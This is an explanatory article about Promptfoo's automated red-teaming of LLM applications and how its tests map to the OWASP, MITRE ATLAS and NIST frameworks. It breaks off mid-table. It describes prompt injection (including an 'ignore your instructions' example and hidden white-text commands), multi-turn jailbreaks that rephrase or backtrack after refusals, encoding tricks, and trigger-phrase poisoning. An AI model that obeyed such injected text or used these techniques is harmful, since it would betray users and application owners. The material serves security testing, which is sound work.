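# Promptfoo's automated red teaming of LLM applications and its mapping to OWASP, NIST and MITRE frameworks

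## What Promptfoo is and why it added red teaming

Promptfoo is an open-source program for testing software that uses large language models (LLMs), the AI systems that generate text in products such as ChatGPT. Ian Webster, then an engineering leader at the chat company Discord, published it in 2023 as a tool for comparing prompts and models. About a year later he added red teaming, in which the program generates attacks on an application, sends them and grades the replies. It also maps the results to three public security and risk frameworks, from OWASP, NIST and MITRE. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was buying the company built around the program.

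### Why ordinary tests miss the failures of LLM applications

An LLM application, such as a shop's customer-service chatbot, is a product built around a large language model. Besides the model, it includes the developer's instructions, sources of data and often tools, such as a search engine or a system for issuing refunds. The shop probably rents the model from a company like OpenAI or Anthropic.

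Programmers usually test software by giving it a known input and comparing the result with a known answer. A function that adds 20 per cent tax should always turn 100 into 120, and if it handles a few well-chosen numbers correctly, the programmer can reasonably trust it with the rest. This method works poorly for chatbots. Customers can word a refund request in endless ways, and a chatbot that handles fifty of them properly may still get the fifty-first wrong. In most products, the model's words are also chosen partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer one minute and a wrong one the next. Even two right answers are rarely identical, so comparing them with an expected text is useless for most purposes.

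The worst security problem comes from the way a model receives its input. The application joins the developer's instructions, the customer's message and any documents it has fetched into one run of text, which the model then continues. Conventional software can keep commands and data apart. For example, a well-written database query treats whatever a customer types in the name field as a name, even if it looks like a command. Developers of LLM applications can label the parts of the text, and model companies train their models to give the developer's part priority, but nothing guarantees that a model will keep to the labels. NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* (2026) traces the weaknesses of these systems to the same openness to natural language that makes them useful.

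### Red teaming, jailbreaks and prompt injection

Red teaming means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. OpenAI's *Red teaming*, part of its developer documentation, distinguishes the practice from ordinary evaluations, or "evals", which measure whether a system behaves as its makers intended, while red teaming examines how it responds to hostile, abusive or unexpected input. People still disagree about the details. CSET (2024), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, attended the DEF CON hacker conference two years in a row to find out what AI red teaming meant in practice. After the second visit, it understood this somewhat better but still had questions about how to do red teaming and how much it can contribute to safety.

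Two kinds of attack are common. One is the jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce what its rules forbid. Suppose a homework tutor for children has a rule against swearing. A pupil asks for a short scene in which a pirate drops an anchor on his foot, and the tutor swears in the pirate's voice. The rule still applied, but the request presented the forbidden output as fiction. According to Promptfoo's *Release Notes*, the company added a similar test in October 2025, which checks whether riddles and rhyming games can get a system to produce profanity.

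Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In a direct injection, the user types the text. For example, someone tells a travel company's chatbot to ignore its instructions and answer only in rhyming couplets, and the chatbot answers the next question about baggage allowance in verse. In an indirect injection, the text arrives in outside content. For example, an office worker asks an email assistant to summarise a message that contains, in white letters on a white background, an instruction for any AI to end its summary with the word "pineapple". The assistant does so, and the worker, who typed nothing unusual, may never find out why.

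A jailbreak and a direct injection can be the same message, since a user who gets a model to drop its instructions often wants something those instructions forbid. Indirect injection poses a different problem for developers because the attacker doesn't need access to the application. The attacker can write an email, web page or product review that the application will later read. If the application can also send messages or move money, the attacker could replace the harmless pineapple instruction with one to forward the inbox.

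### From comparing prompts to attacking applications

The first version of Promptfoo did not include red teaming. Its code repository dates from 28 April 2023 and its first installable package from 3 May, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects. That September, the programmer Simon Willison described it in a short blog post, *promptfoo*, as a command-line tool for judging the quality of a model's output. Users listed prompts in YAML, a simple text format for settings, and added assertions about the replies. One assertion in Willison's example failed any reply containing the phrase "AI language model". The program ran the same prompts through Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 so that the user could compare their replies.

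People still use Promptfoo this way. Willison (2025) tried it on Dave Guarino's tests of how well models answer questions about SNAP, the US food-stamp programme. The rules are complicated and vary by state. For example, every applicant in Texas faces a limit on assets, while most in California do not. A wrong answer could cost a family its food budget, but the person asking the questions in these tests is honest and only wants to know the rules.

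In a July 2024 announcement of its first funding, Promptfoo published Webster's account of leading a team at Discord that built LLM products for millions of people. He found that making the products safe and reliable was the hardest part, and that existing testing and security methods were inadequate. His co-founder, Michael D'Angelo, had run engineering and machine learning at Smile Identity, a firm that verifies people's identities. Insight Partners, a later investor, wrote in *How Promptfoo is restoring trust and security in generative AI* (2025) that Webster worked on the program alone for two years before D'Angelo joined. The public code history suggests closer to one year, unless the count starts with Webster's first ideas in 2022.

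Promptfoo's first red-team release most likely came out in late May or early June 2024, a little over a year after its first package. In Promptfoo's *Releases*, versions 0.54 to 0.59 list only evaluation features, such as new model providers, spreadsheet export and fixes to scoring. Version 0.60.0 then lists "redteam testset generation", in a copy of the release notes on Safety's *Promptfoo* page, which tracks the program's Python package. The copy has no dates, but version 0.60.0 came between 0.58.1, which added GPT-4o, and 0.61.0, which added Codestral. OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, and Mistral released Codestral on 29 May.

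More attacks followed quickly. Version 0.61.0 added a red teaming guide and included D'Angelo's first code contribution. Version 0.62.0 added tests for leaks of personal data, and version 0.63.0 added a test for whether a company's chatbot would recommend competitors. According to the release notes reproduced by Safety, the next two versions covered chatbots that accidentally commit their owners to contracts and chatbots that make political statements. Within a few releases, Webster was reducing false alarms in two of the early tests, and D'Angelo was repairing a poorly performing generator of harmful prompts.

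This list of tests suggests that the founders had application developers in mind. In the funding announcement, Webster argued that red teams at the large AI companies look for major dangers in the models themselves and do not always care about the problems that worry application developers. His examples were an AI that promises a customer a free car, a service agent that reveals what is in a database and a homework tutor that gives political opinions. A model's maker has no reason to forbid political opinions in every application, so someone has to test whether the tutor avoids them.

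The founders later gave two reasons for the change of direction, one technical and one commercial. In *Celebrating 100,000 Users*, a company post of June 2025, D'Angelo wrote that "happy path testing", which checks that things work when users behave as expected, had not been enough. When they sold the company, Webster and D'Angelo wrote in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that worries about security and safety were the biggest obstacle to releasing AI products, especially at large enterprises. Large enterprises are also the customers most able to pay for a security product, so the commercial reason probably mattered a lot. Both accounts come from company announcements written after the event, but the release notes confirm that Promptfoo added evaluation features for a year and then many attacks in quick succession.

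### What the red-team module took over from the evaluation tool

Webster built red teaming into the existing evaluation tool, so users describe a scan in `promptfooconfig.yaml`, the file that already holds their evaluation settings. Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration* lists the main entries in the file's "redteam" section: the targets, which are the applications or models under test; a description of the application's purpose; and the plugins and strategies, which produce the attacks and vary their delivery. Targets are largely the same as the "providers" to which the evaluation tool already sent prompts. Version 0.61.0, the release right after the first red-team feature, greatly widened what users could test by adding a general connection to any web address. They could then attack a finished application, including its instructions and tools, whereas a connection to a model's maker reached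 only the bare model.

Red teaming also kept the evaluation tool's test case, which pairs an input with a rule for judging the reply. A person like Guarino writes the inputs for an evaluation, but a language model generates them for a scan, and Promptfoo's *Getting started* tells new users to expect several hundred. Scans also use parts of the older tool to judge replies. Promptfoo's *How to red team LLM applications* shows how to replace the model that grades replies, for instance with a copy of Llama 3 on the user's own computer, by changing a default setting for test cases.

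Keeping the test cases in files makes a scan repeatable, because a team can send the same generated attacks again next month. If the team generates a new set instead, a change in the number of failures may come from the new attacks rather than the application.

The third feature that red teaming inherited from Promptfoo's earlier testing tool is automation. Many software teams use continuous integration, a service that runs a project's tests each time somebody changes the code and blocks the change if a test fails. Promptfoo worked with such services before it had any attack features, and version 0.57.0 let users choose the signal it returns when a test fails. Red-team scans can run the same way. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, describes teams keeping the configuration file under version control with their code and rerunning the suite at each change. This suits LLM applications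 particularly well, because a developer can greatly alter an application's behaviour by rewording one instruction or switching to a newer model, without changing the rest of the program. In September 2025 Promptfoo added risk scores from 0 to 10, which a team can use to block the release of any version that scores above a chosen limit.

### The sale to OpenAI

On 9 March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it was acquiring Promptfoo and would build its technology into Frontier, OpenAI's platform on which companies create and run what it calls "AI coworkers". These are agents, LLM applications that answer questions and also carry out tasks with tools. OpenAI had launched Frontier on 5 February, according to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*. Companies give such agents access to customer records, data warehouses and internal ticketing systems,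 so a successful prompt injection can do far more damage than in a chatbot that only answers questions.

OpenAI plans to build automated red teaming into Frontier, covering prompt injection, jailbreaks, data leaks, misuse of tools and behaviour outside a company's policy. Testing would start earlier, while developers are still building an agent. The platform would also keep records of testing over time, which companies could use to show regulators or auditors what they checked.

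Neither side disclosed the price. The Next Web counted about 23.4 million dollars of investment in Promptfoo by then, with 5 million from a 2024 round led by Andreessen Horowitz and 18.4 million from a July 2025 round led by Insight Partners. The company had 23 employees. The March announcement described the deal as not yet closed, but a notice dated 16 March on Promptfoo's project page says the company "has joined OpenAI".

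In July 2024 Promptfoo said that 25,000 engineers used the program. Webster and D'Angelo later wrote that more than 350,000 developers had used it and that 130,000 did so each month, and OpenAI said that over 25 per cent of Fortune 500 companies trusted it. These are the companies' own counts. The largest includes everyone who ever tried the program, so the monthly figure is a better guide to current use. Most of these people use the free version or started with it, which explains why many of them first wanted to know what would happen to the open-source project.

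The founders said they would keep maintaining the open-source project and supporting models from many companies. In a discussion opened by the user Areibman on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, D'Angelo added that the code would stay public under the same licence and that the team would keep reviewing outside contributions. OpenAI also committed to continuing the project. The promise to support other companies' models matters to anyone who uses the tool, which OpenAI now owns, to test products built on Anthropic's or Google's models. If OpenAI broke that promise, the MIT licence would offer some protection because it lets anyone copy, change and sell the code. Outsiders could carry on from the last public version, though they would need people and money to keep up with new attacks.

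### Licence, limits and products in late 2026

So far the promise has held. Promptfoo's project page describes it as part of OpenAI and open source under the MIT licence. Releases continued after the sale, and the newest in Ecosyste.ms's index in early June 2026 was version 0.121.13, dated 28 May. The page also advertises that evaluations run entirely on the user's machine and that prompts never leave it, but this can be true only of the Promptfoo program itself, because prompts must be sent to OpenAI's or Anthropic's servers if the model under test runs there.

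Promptfoo's code is free, but free scanning is limited because each scan uses language models to generate attacks and grade replies, which costs money. Sacra's *Promptfoo Probe-Based Pricing Model* puts the free allowance at 10,000 probes a month, where a probe is one request to the target. That covers 20 scans of 500 probes each, enough for a small team with one chatbot. Attacks that unfold over a conversation use up the allowance faster, since each turn is a new request. Enterprise customers pay for a larger allowance, single sign-on, access controls, reports and the option to run the whole system on their own servers. The allowance figure comes from Sacra, not OpenAI, which may have changed the terms since.

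OpenAI now also sells a managed service called OpenAI Red Teaming. Its documentation directs developers who want to run their own tests to the open-source Promptfoo. The managed service is for enterprises that need more coordination, review and reporting than a local scan allows. Customers may submit only code and other assets that they own or are expressly authorized to test.

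## How a scan generates, delivers and grades attacks

A Promptfoo scan starts with a written description of an application and ends with a list of the application's failures. Some steps in between run on the user's machine, and others usually run on Promptfoo's servers.

### Describing the application

Suppose a shop wants to test a chatbot that looks up orders and issues refunds. The shop first writes a description of the chatbot's purpose, stating that customers log in, may see only their own orders, and can get a refund within 30 days. Promptfoo's sample description, for a healthcare assistant, is much longer. It covers what the assistant can do, which records it may and may not open, who uses it, and what security measures it has, and includes sample patient and prescription numbers.

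A detailed description helps because the model that writes the attacks uses it to come up with plausible requests, and the grader uses it to decide whether a reply broke a rule. If the shop's description omits the 30-day limit, the scan may never test a late refund request, and the grader may pass a reply that grants one. If an application behaves differently for different people, the user can define "contexts", such as a customer and an administrator, and Promptfoo generates a separate set of tests for each.

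The user then connects the target. Promptfoo's *Architecture* lists over 30 target types, including web addresses, bare models, custom scripts and a browser that the program operates by typing and clicking. Since the scanner runs on the user's own machine, it can also reach test systems inside a company's network.

### Plugins: what to test

A plugin is a component that generates test inputs for one type of weakness and defines what counts as failure. According to Promptfoo's *Custom Plugins*, users who write their own plugin supply a generator, with instructions for writing attacks, and a grader, with criteria for judging replies. One sample plugin tests whether a chatbot will claim to be human. Its generator has instructions to write role-playing requests, and its grader fails any reply that implies a human is speaking.

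Published counts of the plugins differ. Promptfoo's quick-start guide still advertises "50+ vulnerability types", but in June 2026 its *Red Team Plugins* gave a total of 157 in six categories, which matches the full list on that page. Two of the 157 are bundles of other plugins for coding agents, leaving 155 separate ones. The number may have grown since, as Promptfoo had reached version 0.125.1 by 25 October, according to Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026).

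| Category | Plugins | Examples of what they test |
|---|---|---|
| Security and access control | 58 | Reading another user's records; exposing personal data; obeying instructions hidden in a web page |
| Compliance and legal | 42 | Making contracts without approval; writing discriminatory housing advertisements |
| Trust and safety | 30 | Hate speech; encouraging self-harm; poor medical triage |
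| Brand | 14 | Recommending competitors; giving political opinions; inventing facts |
| Dataset | 11 | Ready-made prompts from research collections such as HarmBench and ToxicChat |
| Custom | 2 | The user's own policies; the user's own list of prompts |

Three of the access-control plugins matter for the shop. `bola` tests whether a user can reach someone else's records, such as another customer's order. `bfla` tests whether a user can carry out actions reserved for others, such as approving an exceptional refund. `rbac` tests whether the application respects each role's permissions. Four other plugins cover personal data. They test for direct disclosure, leaks from a connected database, leaks from session data, and social engineering, in which the attacker tricks the chatbot into giving the data away.

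The categories are only a rough guide. For example, Promptfoo files a test for dangerous drug interactions under security and a test for chemical weapons under compliance. It is safer to choose plugins by name and skip those that can't apply. Promptfoo's *Types of LLM vulnerabilities* gives the example of a chatbot with only one kind of user, where an attacker can't gain another role's access because there are no other roles.

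Custom policies cover rules that are too specific for a general plugin to include. One of Promptfoo's examples, which would suit the shop well, forbids refunds after the return window unless a manager has approved an exception. Promptfoo advises users to keep each policy to one rule, and it generates tests and reports results for each policy separately. Users can also select groups of plugins through presets such as `owasp:llm`, which contains the plugins Promptfoo has assigned to the OWASP LLM Top 10.

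### Strategies: how to deliver it

A strategy changes how a plugin's inputs are delivered, through rewording, encoding or conversation, but does not change the criteria for failure. NVISO gives the example of combining the hate-speech plugin with leetspeak, which replaces letters with numbers and symbols. The application fails if it produces hate speech, whether the request was in leetspeak or plain English.

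Promptfoo doesn't always follow this distinction. It treats ASCII smuggling, a way of hiding text, as a plugin, but treats hiding text inside emoji as a strategy. Still, a component is usually a plugin if it has its own definition of failure and a strategy otherwise.

The simplest strategies apply a fixed transformation to a request, such as encoding it in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits, putting it into Morse code or an image, or wrapping it in a well-known jailbreak template. They don't use an attacker model, so they take little compute and usually give the same output each time. The aim is to get past a filter that looks for forbidden words but can't read the encoded version. Promptfoo's *Red Team Strategies* warns that such attacks are easy to detect and that model companies have often trained their models to resist them.

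In single-turn search, an attacker model revises its prompt after each reply. Promptfoo's *Iterative Jailbreaks Strategy* describes the basic version, in which the attacker model responds to a refusal by rewording the request or giving a more respectable reason for it. Each attempt is meant to work on its own as a single message. A more elaborate version, `jailbreak:meta`, records which types of attack have failed and switches to a different type instead of refining the same one.

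In a multi-turn attack, the attacker model holds a conversation with the target. Crescendo, a strategy inspired by Microsoft research, starts with a harmless question near the forbidden subject and gradually asks for more. If the target refuses, the attacker returns to an earlier point in the conversation and tries a different approach. This works because Promptfoo by default resends the whole conversation with each turn and can leave out the refusal. A customer typing into the shop's chat window can't do this. For applications that store the conversation themselves, the user can set Promptfoo to send only the newest message. Hydra, Promptfoo's recommended multi-turn strategy, then stops backtracking, which makes the test more realistic but the attacker weaker.

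An attack can also stall because the shop's customer-service chatbot may ask for an order number before it discusses a refund. Promptfoo can answer such questions automatically, but its *Multi-turn Jailbreaks Strategy* says this feature is off by default to save time and money. Without it, the chatbot might pass only because the attacker never got to ask for the refund.

| Kind | Strategy | Requests to the target per test case | When it stops |
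|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed transformation | Base64, Morse code | 1 | After the reply |
| Single-turn search | `jailbreak` | Up to 4 by default | At the first success or the limit |
| Single-turn search | `jailbreak:meta` | Up to 10 by default | At the first success, at the limit, or when the attacker model concludes that the target is secure |
| Multi-turn conversation | Crescendo, GOAT | 5 turns in Promptfoo's sample settings | At the first success, unless the user asks it to continue, or at the turn limit |
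| Multi-turn conversation | Hydra | Up to 10 turns by default, with up to 10 backtracks | At the first success or either limit |

The limits are a better guide to cost than Promptfoo's ratings, which are inconsistent. Promptfoo rates the basic `jailbreak` strategy as high-cost in its list of strategies, medium-cost on the strategy's own page and low-cost relative to Hydra in *Hydra Multi-turn Strategy*. The search and multi-turn strategies also call the attacker model for each attempt, so counting only requests to the target underestimates their cost.

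### From 50 inputs to 150 test cases

Suppose the shop selects 5 plugins with 10 tests each. The plugins write 50 inputs. According to Promptfoo's *Basic Strategy*, a scan keeps these originals by default, and each strategy adds its own versions. Two strategies therefore add 50 test cases each:

5 plugins × 10 tests × (1 set of originals + 2 strategies) = 150 test cases

The sum matches Promptfoo's configuration rules, which set the number of tests per plugin and apply strategies to all plugins unless the user restricts them. The default of 5 tests per plugin would give 75 cases. If the shop switches the originals off, 100 of the 150 remain. Adding languages or contexts increases the total. In January 2026, Promptfoo introduced a cap on the number of tests per strategy, which reduces it.

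A scan can send far more probes, or requests to the target, than it has test cases. If the shop's two strategies are Base64 and `jailbreak:meta`, the original and encoded cases need 100 requests, and the `jailbreak:meta` search may try 10 times on each of its 50 cases, for another 500. The scan could use 600 probes in total. The free allowance, which Agent Security Index still put at 10,000 probes a month in November 2026, would cover 16 such scans. Because the search stops when it succeeds, scanning a well-defended chatbot uses more of the allowance than scanning a weak one.

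### Grading and the report

The grader, a language model, marks each of the application's replies as a pass or a fail. It uses written criteria, most of which come from the plugin, and also takes the application's purpose into account. A pass means the application behaved properly, so a successful attack counts as a failed test.

Users can adjust the criteria by writing extra guidance, which overrides the standard criteria where the two conflict. For instance, a bank might tell the grader that its chatbot may name investment funds but must not recommend one. Users can also supply sample replies marked as passes or failures, with reasons. Promptfoo's *Best Practices for Configuring AI Red Teaming* recommends adding samples while reading through reports, and claims that a handful of good ones quickly improves grading. Either kind of change can alter the number of failures even if the application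 stays the same, so a team comparing two scans should use the same criteria for both. Paying customers can apply new criteria to old results without attacking the application again.

The report groups the failures by type of weakness and severity, shows the attack and the reply for each, and suggests fixes. Severity is critical, high, medium or low, and usually depends on the plugin rather than on what happened in the test. If the shop rates its refund policy as medium, improper refunds of £5 and £5,000 both appear as medium. One exception is the plugin that tests whether an attacker can make the application fetch internal web addresses. Its grader has distinguished levels of severity since December 2025. Users can change the default levels, and probably should before using the report to decide what to fix first.

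### What leaves the user's machine

The program on the user's machine always sends the attacks to the target, but other machines often write the attacks and grade the replies. According to Promptfoo's *Data Handling and Privacy*, Promptfoo's servers do both tasks for users who have neither an OpenAI key nor a ChatGPT login that Promptfoo can use. To write attacks, the servers receive the application's purpose, the plugin settings and the user's email address. To grade replies, they receive each attack, the target's reply and the grading criteria. The general FAQ's statement that all data stays on the user's machine unless the user chooses to share it is therefore wrong for default red-team scans.

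With an OpenAI key, much of this traffic goes to the user's own OpenAI account instead, but a key alone won't keep a typical scan off Promptfoo's servers. Promptfoo lists 115 of its 157 plugins as using those servers in the free edition, including `bola`, `bfla` and nearly all the harmful-content tests. The two strategies it recommends for most users, `jailbreak:meta` and Hydra, also need its cloud service.

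The replies are the most sensitive part because, if an attack on the shop's chatbot succeeds, a reply containing a real customer's address goes to whoever runs the grader. The shop can avoid this by testing a copy of the chatbot that uses invented customer data. Promptfoo also warns users not to enter real passwords or keys in its set-up forms, because some of these forms send their contents to its servers.

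A user can switch off remote generation but loses the plugins that depend on it. Promptfoo also cautions that most local models produce low-quality attacks, and that switching off remote generation doesn't cut the program off from the network. For complete isolation, it sells an enterprise edition that runs on the customer's own servers. Since OpenAI now owns Promptfoo, both default routes lead to OpenAI, which may matter to a company that competes with it. Such a company can choose another provider's model, though Promptfoo warns that some providers, including Anthropic, may close accounts that generate harmful test cases.

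The cloud service and the attacker models also make scans harder to repeat. Resending the saved test cases works well for the original inputs and for fixed transformations. In a search or a conversation, the attacker model writes most of its messages in response to the target's replies, so the saved file can fix only the starting point. Hydra also stores successful tactics and reuses them in later tests of the same scan, so adding one plugin could change the results of another. For regression testing, Promptfoo offers the Retry strategy, which adds previously failed cases to the next scan.

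### NVISO's test of a vulnerable application

In February 2026 Tanguy Snoeck, a consultant at the security firm NVISO, published a small test that shows the whole process. Snoeck built a deliberately vulnerable chatbot with ChainLit, a Python framework for chat applications. The chatbot had three tools, for reporting the weather, retrieving documents from a company's SharePoint store and sending emails. All three returned made-up data.

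The application had two users. An administrator could use every tool, while an ordinary user could only ask about the weather. The application put a short note about the user's role and permissions in front of each message and relied on the model to obey the note. No code checked whether the user was allowed to use a tool, so an attacker only had to persuade the model.

Snoeck ran the `bfla`, `bola` and `rbac` plugins without an added strategy. The grader passed the application on 93.33 per cent of the tests. Snoeck then read the results and found one successful attack that the grader had missed, which lowered the figure to 86.66 per cent. The post doesn't give the number of tests, but a drop of 6.67 percentage points for one test implies 15, which matches three plugins at the default of five tests each. The grader therefore caught one of the two successful attacks.

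The chatbot's replies were inconsistent. In one test, a user who claimed to be travelling asked for a confidential file on planned acquisitions, and the chatbot refused. In another, a user who claimed to be new to the purchasing department asked for airline contract rates. The chatbot replied with what it presented as the contents of the file, so the grader failed the reply. Since a model can invent a document's contents, a person would still need to check the application's logs to confirm that the tool had run.

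Snoeck then repeated the test with the iterative jailbreak strategy. After manual corrections, the pass rate was 73.3 per cent. Snoeck calls this a 10 per cent increase in successful attacks, but the post's figures show a rise of about 13 percentage points, from 13.3 to 26.7 per cent. The higher rate would be 4 successes in 15 tests, or 8 in 30 if the scan also kept the original inputs. With so few tests, chance could explain the difference, and Snoeck warns that a strategy won't always help. Snoeck also suggests allowing more tries, citing research in which a related method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning, needed 16.2 tries on average to break GPT-4o. That is about four times the default limit of Promptfoo's iterative strategy.

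The application had no real access control, yet it passed nearly three-quarters of the tests even against the stronger attack, because the model usually followed the note about permissions. A few lines of code that checked the user's role before running a tool would have blocked all the unauthorised requests, however persuasive they were.

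## What the OWASP, NIST and MITRE labels stand for

NVISO's tester chose three plugins by name. Users can instead pick a preset, such as `owasp:llm`, `mitre:atlas` or `nist:ai:measure`, and get results under that framework's headings. Managers, customers and auditors may rely heavily on those headings, so it matters how well the tests fit them.

### A list of risks, a catalogue of attacks and a set of outcomes

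OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit best known for ranking security risks in web applications. Its Top 10 for LLM Applications does the same for products built on language models. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, each entry describes a risk, gives examples of attacks and suggests defences.

ATLAS is a catalogue of what attackers do to AI systems. It comes from MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the government, and is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. A tactic in ATLAS is an attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, and a technique is a method of reaching it. For instance, Exfiltration is the tactic of stealing data, and one technique for it is to make an AI agent send the data out with its own tools. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* counts 16 tactics and 84 techniques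 in the November 2025 version. According to MITRE's *Secure AI v2 Release* (2026), ATLAS now has monthly releases, so a mapping to it can go out of date within weeks.

The US agency NIST (National Institute of Standards and Technology) wrote the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF). According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, the framework was released on 26 January 2023 and is voluntary. It sets out what an organisation should achieve under four functions called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Promptfoo's preset deals with Measure, which has 22 numbered items. Under item 2.10, for example, an organisation should examine and document its system's privacy risk. NIST warns in *AI RMF Core* (2023) that the framework's actions "do not constitute a checklist".

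A transcript of an attack on the shop's chatbot can show a risk from OWASP's list or a technique from ATLAS. It is much weaker evidence about NIST's items, because most of them concern what the shop itself has done.

### What a pass under a heading means

Promptfoo chooses the plugins in each preset and can put one plugin under several headings. For example, the `rbac` plugin, which tests role permissions, might catch the shop's chatbot approving a refund that only a manager may approve. Promptfoo's *OWASP LLM Top 10* preset lists `rbac` under both excessive agency and "vector and embedding weaknesses", which concern how an application looks up documents. Its *MITRE ATLAS* preset lists the plugin under Reconnaissance, and its *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* preset lists it under privacy and data protection. The improper refund could therefore count as a failure under four headings, though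 only excessive agency describes it well.

A pass under a heading means that the plugins Promptfoo put there found no failure. It is easy to read more into it, partly because people use three words loosely:

- **Mapping** means that somebody has filed a test under a heading.
- **Coverage** is how much of the heading's subject the tests reach. It can be small even where a mapping exists.
- **Compliance** means that an organisation has met a set of requirements, which usually takes policies, records and people as well as tests.

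The NIST AI RMF is voluntary, so it has no pass mark, although Promptfoo offers "NIST AI RMF compliance testing". A regulator or a customer's contract could still require a company to follow the framework, and the company would then need much more than a scan report to show that it does.

### How well the tests fit OWASP's risks

Prompt injection, LLM01 on OWASP's list, suits a scan very well because the attack is text that the scan can send, and the reply often shows whether it worked. Testing for indirect injection takes more preparation because the user must tell Promptfoo which part of the prompt holds outside content. In Promptfoo's example, a travel chatbot's instructions include the customer's name, so an attacker could hide a command in the name field.

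Promptfoo's plugins match OWASP's definition less closely for sensitive information disclosure (LLM02). That definition includes personal data, financial details, business secrets, passwords and source code. The plugins that Promptfoo lists for LLM02 all test for personal data and privacy. Promptfoo suggests that users write their own plugins for the rest, and gives a sample that tries to get sales figures out of an online shop's chatbot. A shop that runs only the listed plugins can pass LLM02 even if its chatbot discloses sales figures.

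Supply chain risks (LLM03) come from the models, data sources and tools that a developer gets from other people. A conversation with a chatbot can't show where its model came from or who has altered it. Promptfoo suggests running the same attacks on the old and new versions of a model before switching, which may reveal that the new one behaves worse. It also offers ModelAudit, which scans model files for malicious code, but the shop has no file to scan because it rents its model from another company.

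Data and model poisoning (LLM04) means tampering with the data a model learns from. Promptfoo acknowledges that it can't directly prevent this, only help detect its effects. Its plugins for LLM04 test for harmful replies, invented facts and too much trust in what the user says. Models that haven't been poisoned also have these faults, so a failure is weak evidence of tampering. A pass isn't very reassuring either, because an attacker can train a model to misbehave only when it sees a particular phrase, which the scan would have to include by chance. Promptfoo gets closer to a real attack with a tool that creates poisoned documents for the user to add to the application's knowledge base, but it describes this tool under LLM08, vector and embedding weaknesses.

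Excessive agency (LLM06) means that an application can do more damage than it should when its model goes wrong. OWASP traces it to unnecessary functions, permissions or autonomy, which are all part of the application's design. In NVISO's chatbot, for example, a developer could have found the missing permission check by reading the code.

### The 2026 edition of OWASP's list

OWASP (2026) published a new edition on 3 August, with rankings informed by thousands of real incidents. On 8 September, Promptfoo's guide still used the 2025 numbers, and eight of the ten now refer to a different risk:

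| Number | 2025 edition, used by Promptfoo | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Prompt injection |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Sensitive information disclosure |
| 3 | Supply chain | Excessive agency |
| 4 | Data and model poisoning | Supply chain |
| 5 | Improper output handling | Data and model poisoning |
| 6 | Excessive agency | Unbounded consumption |
| 7 | System prompt leakage | Misinformation |
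| 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Hidden context exposure |
| 9 | Misinformation | Vector and embedding weaknesses |
| 10 | Unbounded consumption | Improper output handling |

If a customer sees a pass for LLM04 in the shop's report and looks up number four in the current edition, they will find an entry on supply chains. The names are more reliable than the numbers, but they change too. "Hidden context exposure" appears to have replaced "system prompt leakage" and probably covers more than the developer's instructions.

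The most important change is that excessive agency rose from sixth place to third. When OWASP announced the edition, Steve Wilson, the list's founder, advised developers to assume that AI "will sometimes fail or be fooled" and to put enforceable controls around what it can reach. Promptfoo can measure how often the shop's chatbot gets fooled, but the shop has to check for itself whether anything would then stop an improper refund.

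### What OWASP's listing of Promptfoo means

In its guide, Promptfoo also mentions that OWASP has listed it as a security solution for generative AI. OWASP's *AI Security Landscape*, a directory of such products, carries a notice that it is not an endorsement. On 17 November 2026 the directory had 238 commercial entries and 40 open-source ones. An older version, OWASP's *AI Security Solutions Landscape*, was open to contributions, which OWASP reviewed for accuracy. That review might catch a false description of a product, but it wouldn't show how many weaknesses the product finds.

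The AI Exchange, a separate OWASP project, also lists Promptfoo as one of five open-source tools for red teaming generative AI. This list is much shorter, so it is somewhat better evidence that specialists take the program seriously. Buyers who want to judge a tool themselves can use OWASP's published criteria, which are meant to separate meaningful testing from superficial "jailbreak-only" products. The criteria cover how realistic the attacks are and how rigorous the evaluation is.

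### ATLAS: 15 tactics out of 16

On 19 July 2026, Promptfoo's guide to ATLAS listed "mapped checks" for 15 of the 16 tactics and marked the other, AI Model Access, as a coverage gap. The gap is understandable because this tactic concerns how an attacker gains access to a model, whereas a scan starts with a working connection to the target. It is still notable because, according to the security company Akto, AI Model Access is one of only two ATLAS tactics with no meaningful equivalent in ATT&CK. The guide also says that Promptfoo's full configuration tests a system "against all MITRE ATLAS tactics", which its own table shows is wrong.

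Even the figure of 15 is a poor measure of coverage, because Promptfoo treats a tactic as a gap only if no plugin tests it directly. One plugin is enough to count as a mapping, yet the November 2025 version has 84 techniques, an average of more than five per tactic. Promptfoo names six techniques that its plugins map to, including prompt injection and tampering with an agent's tools. But its presets select plugins by tactic, so users can't tell from a preset's name which techniques the scan will try.

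Some of the mappings are good. For Exfiltration, Promptfoo tries to extract personal data and the developer's instructions, as a data thief would. The mapping for Resource Development is much worse. Promptfoo correctly describes this tactic as attackers creating, buying or compromising what they need for an attack, such as a web address that resembles the shop's or a set of malicious prompts. But its plugins test whether the target will help with cybercrime, illegal drugs or weapons of mass destruction.

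The cybercrime plugin has some connection to Resource Development, because a chatbot that writes malicious code could supply an attacker with tools, though the victim would probably be someone other than the shop. The drugs plugin has almost nothing to do with attacks on AI systems. If the shop's chatbot refuses to explain how to make methamphetamine, the shop learns nothing about who is preparing to attack it. No scan could reveal that, because the preparation happens on the attacker's own computers. Promptfoo would do better to mark Resource Development as a second gap.

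Only some of the plugins that Promptfoo lists under Reconnaissance, the gathering of information before an attack, fit that label. The plugin that tries to extract the developer's instructions belongs there, because this is a typical first step for an attacker. The `competitors` plugin fits less well, because a chatbot that praises a competitor's products embarrasses its owner but gives an attacker very little useful information.

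### Where Promptfoo's wording differs from NIST's

The NIST guide has a more basic problem, which is that some of its items aren't NIST's. The table compares shortened wording from Promptfoo's guide of 26 July 2026 and the official text as it stood on 12 July.

| MEASURE item | Promptfoo's wording | NIST's wording | Promptfoo's plugins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | Regular evaluation for safety risks | Monitoring of the system's behaviour in production | Excessive agency, misinformation |
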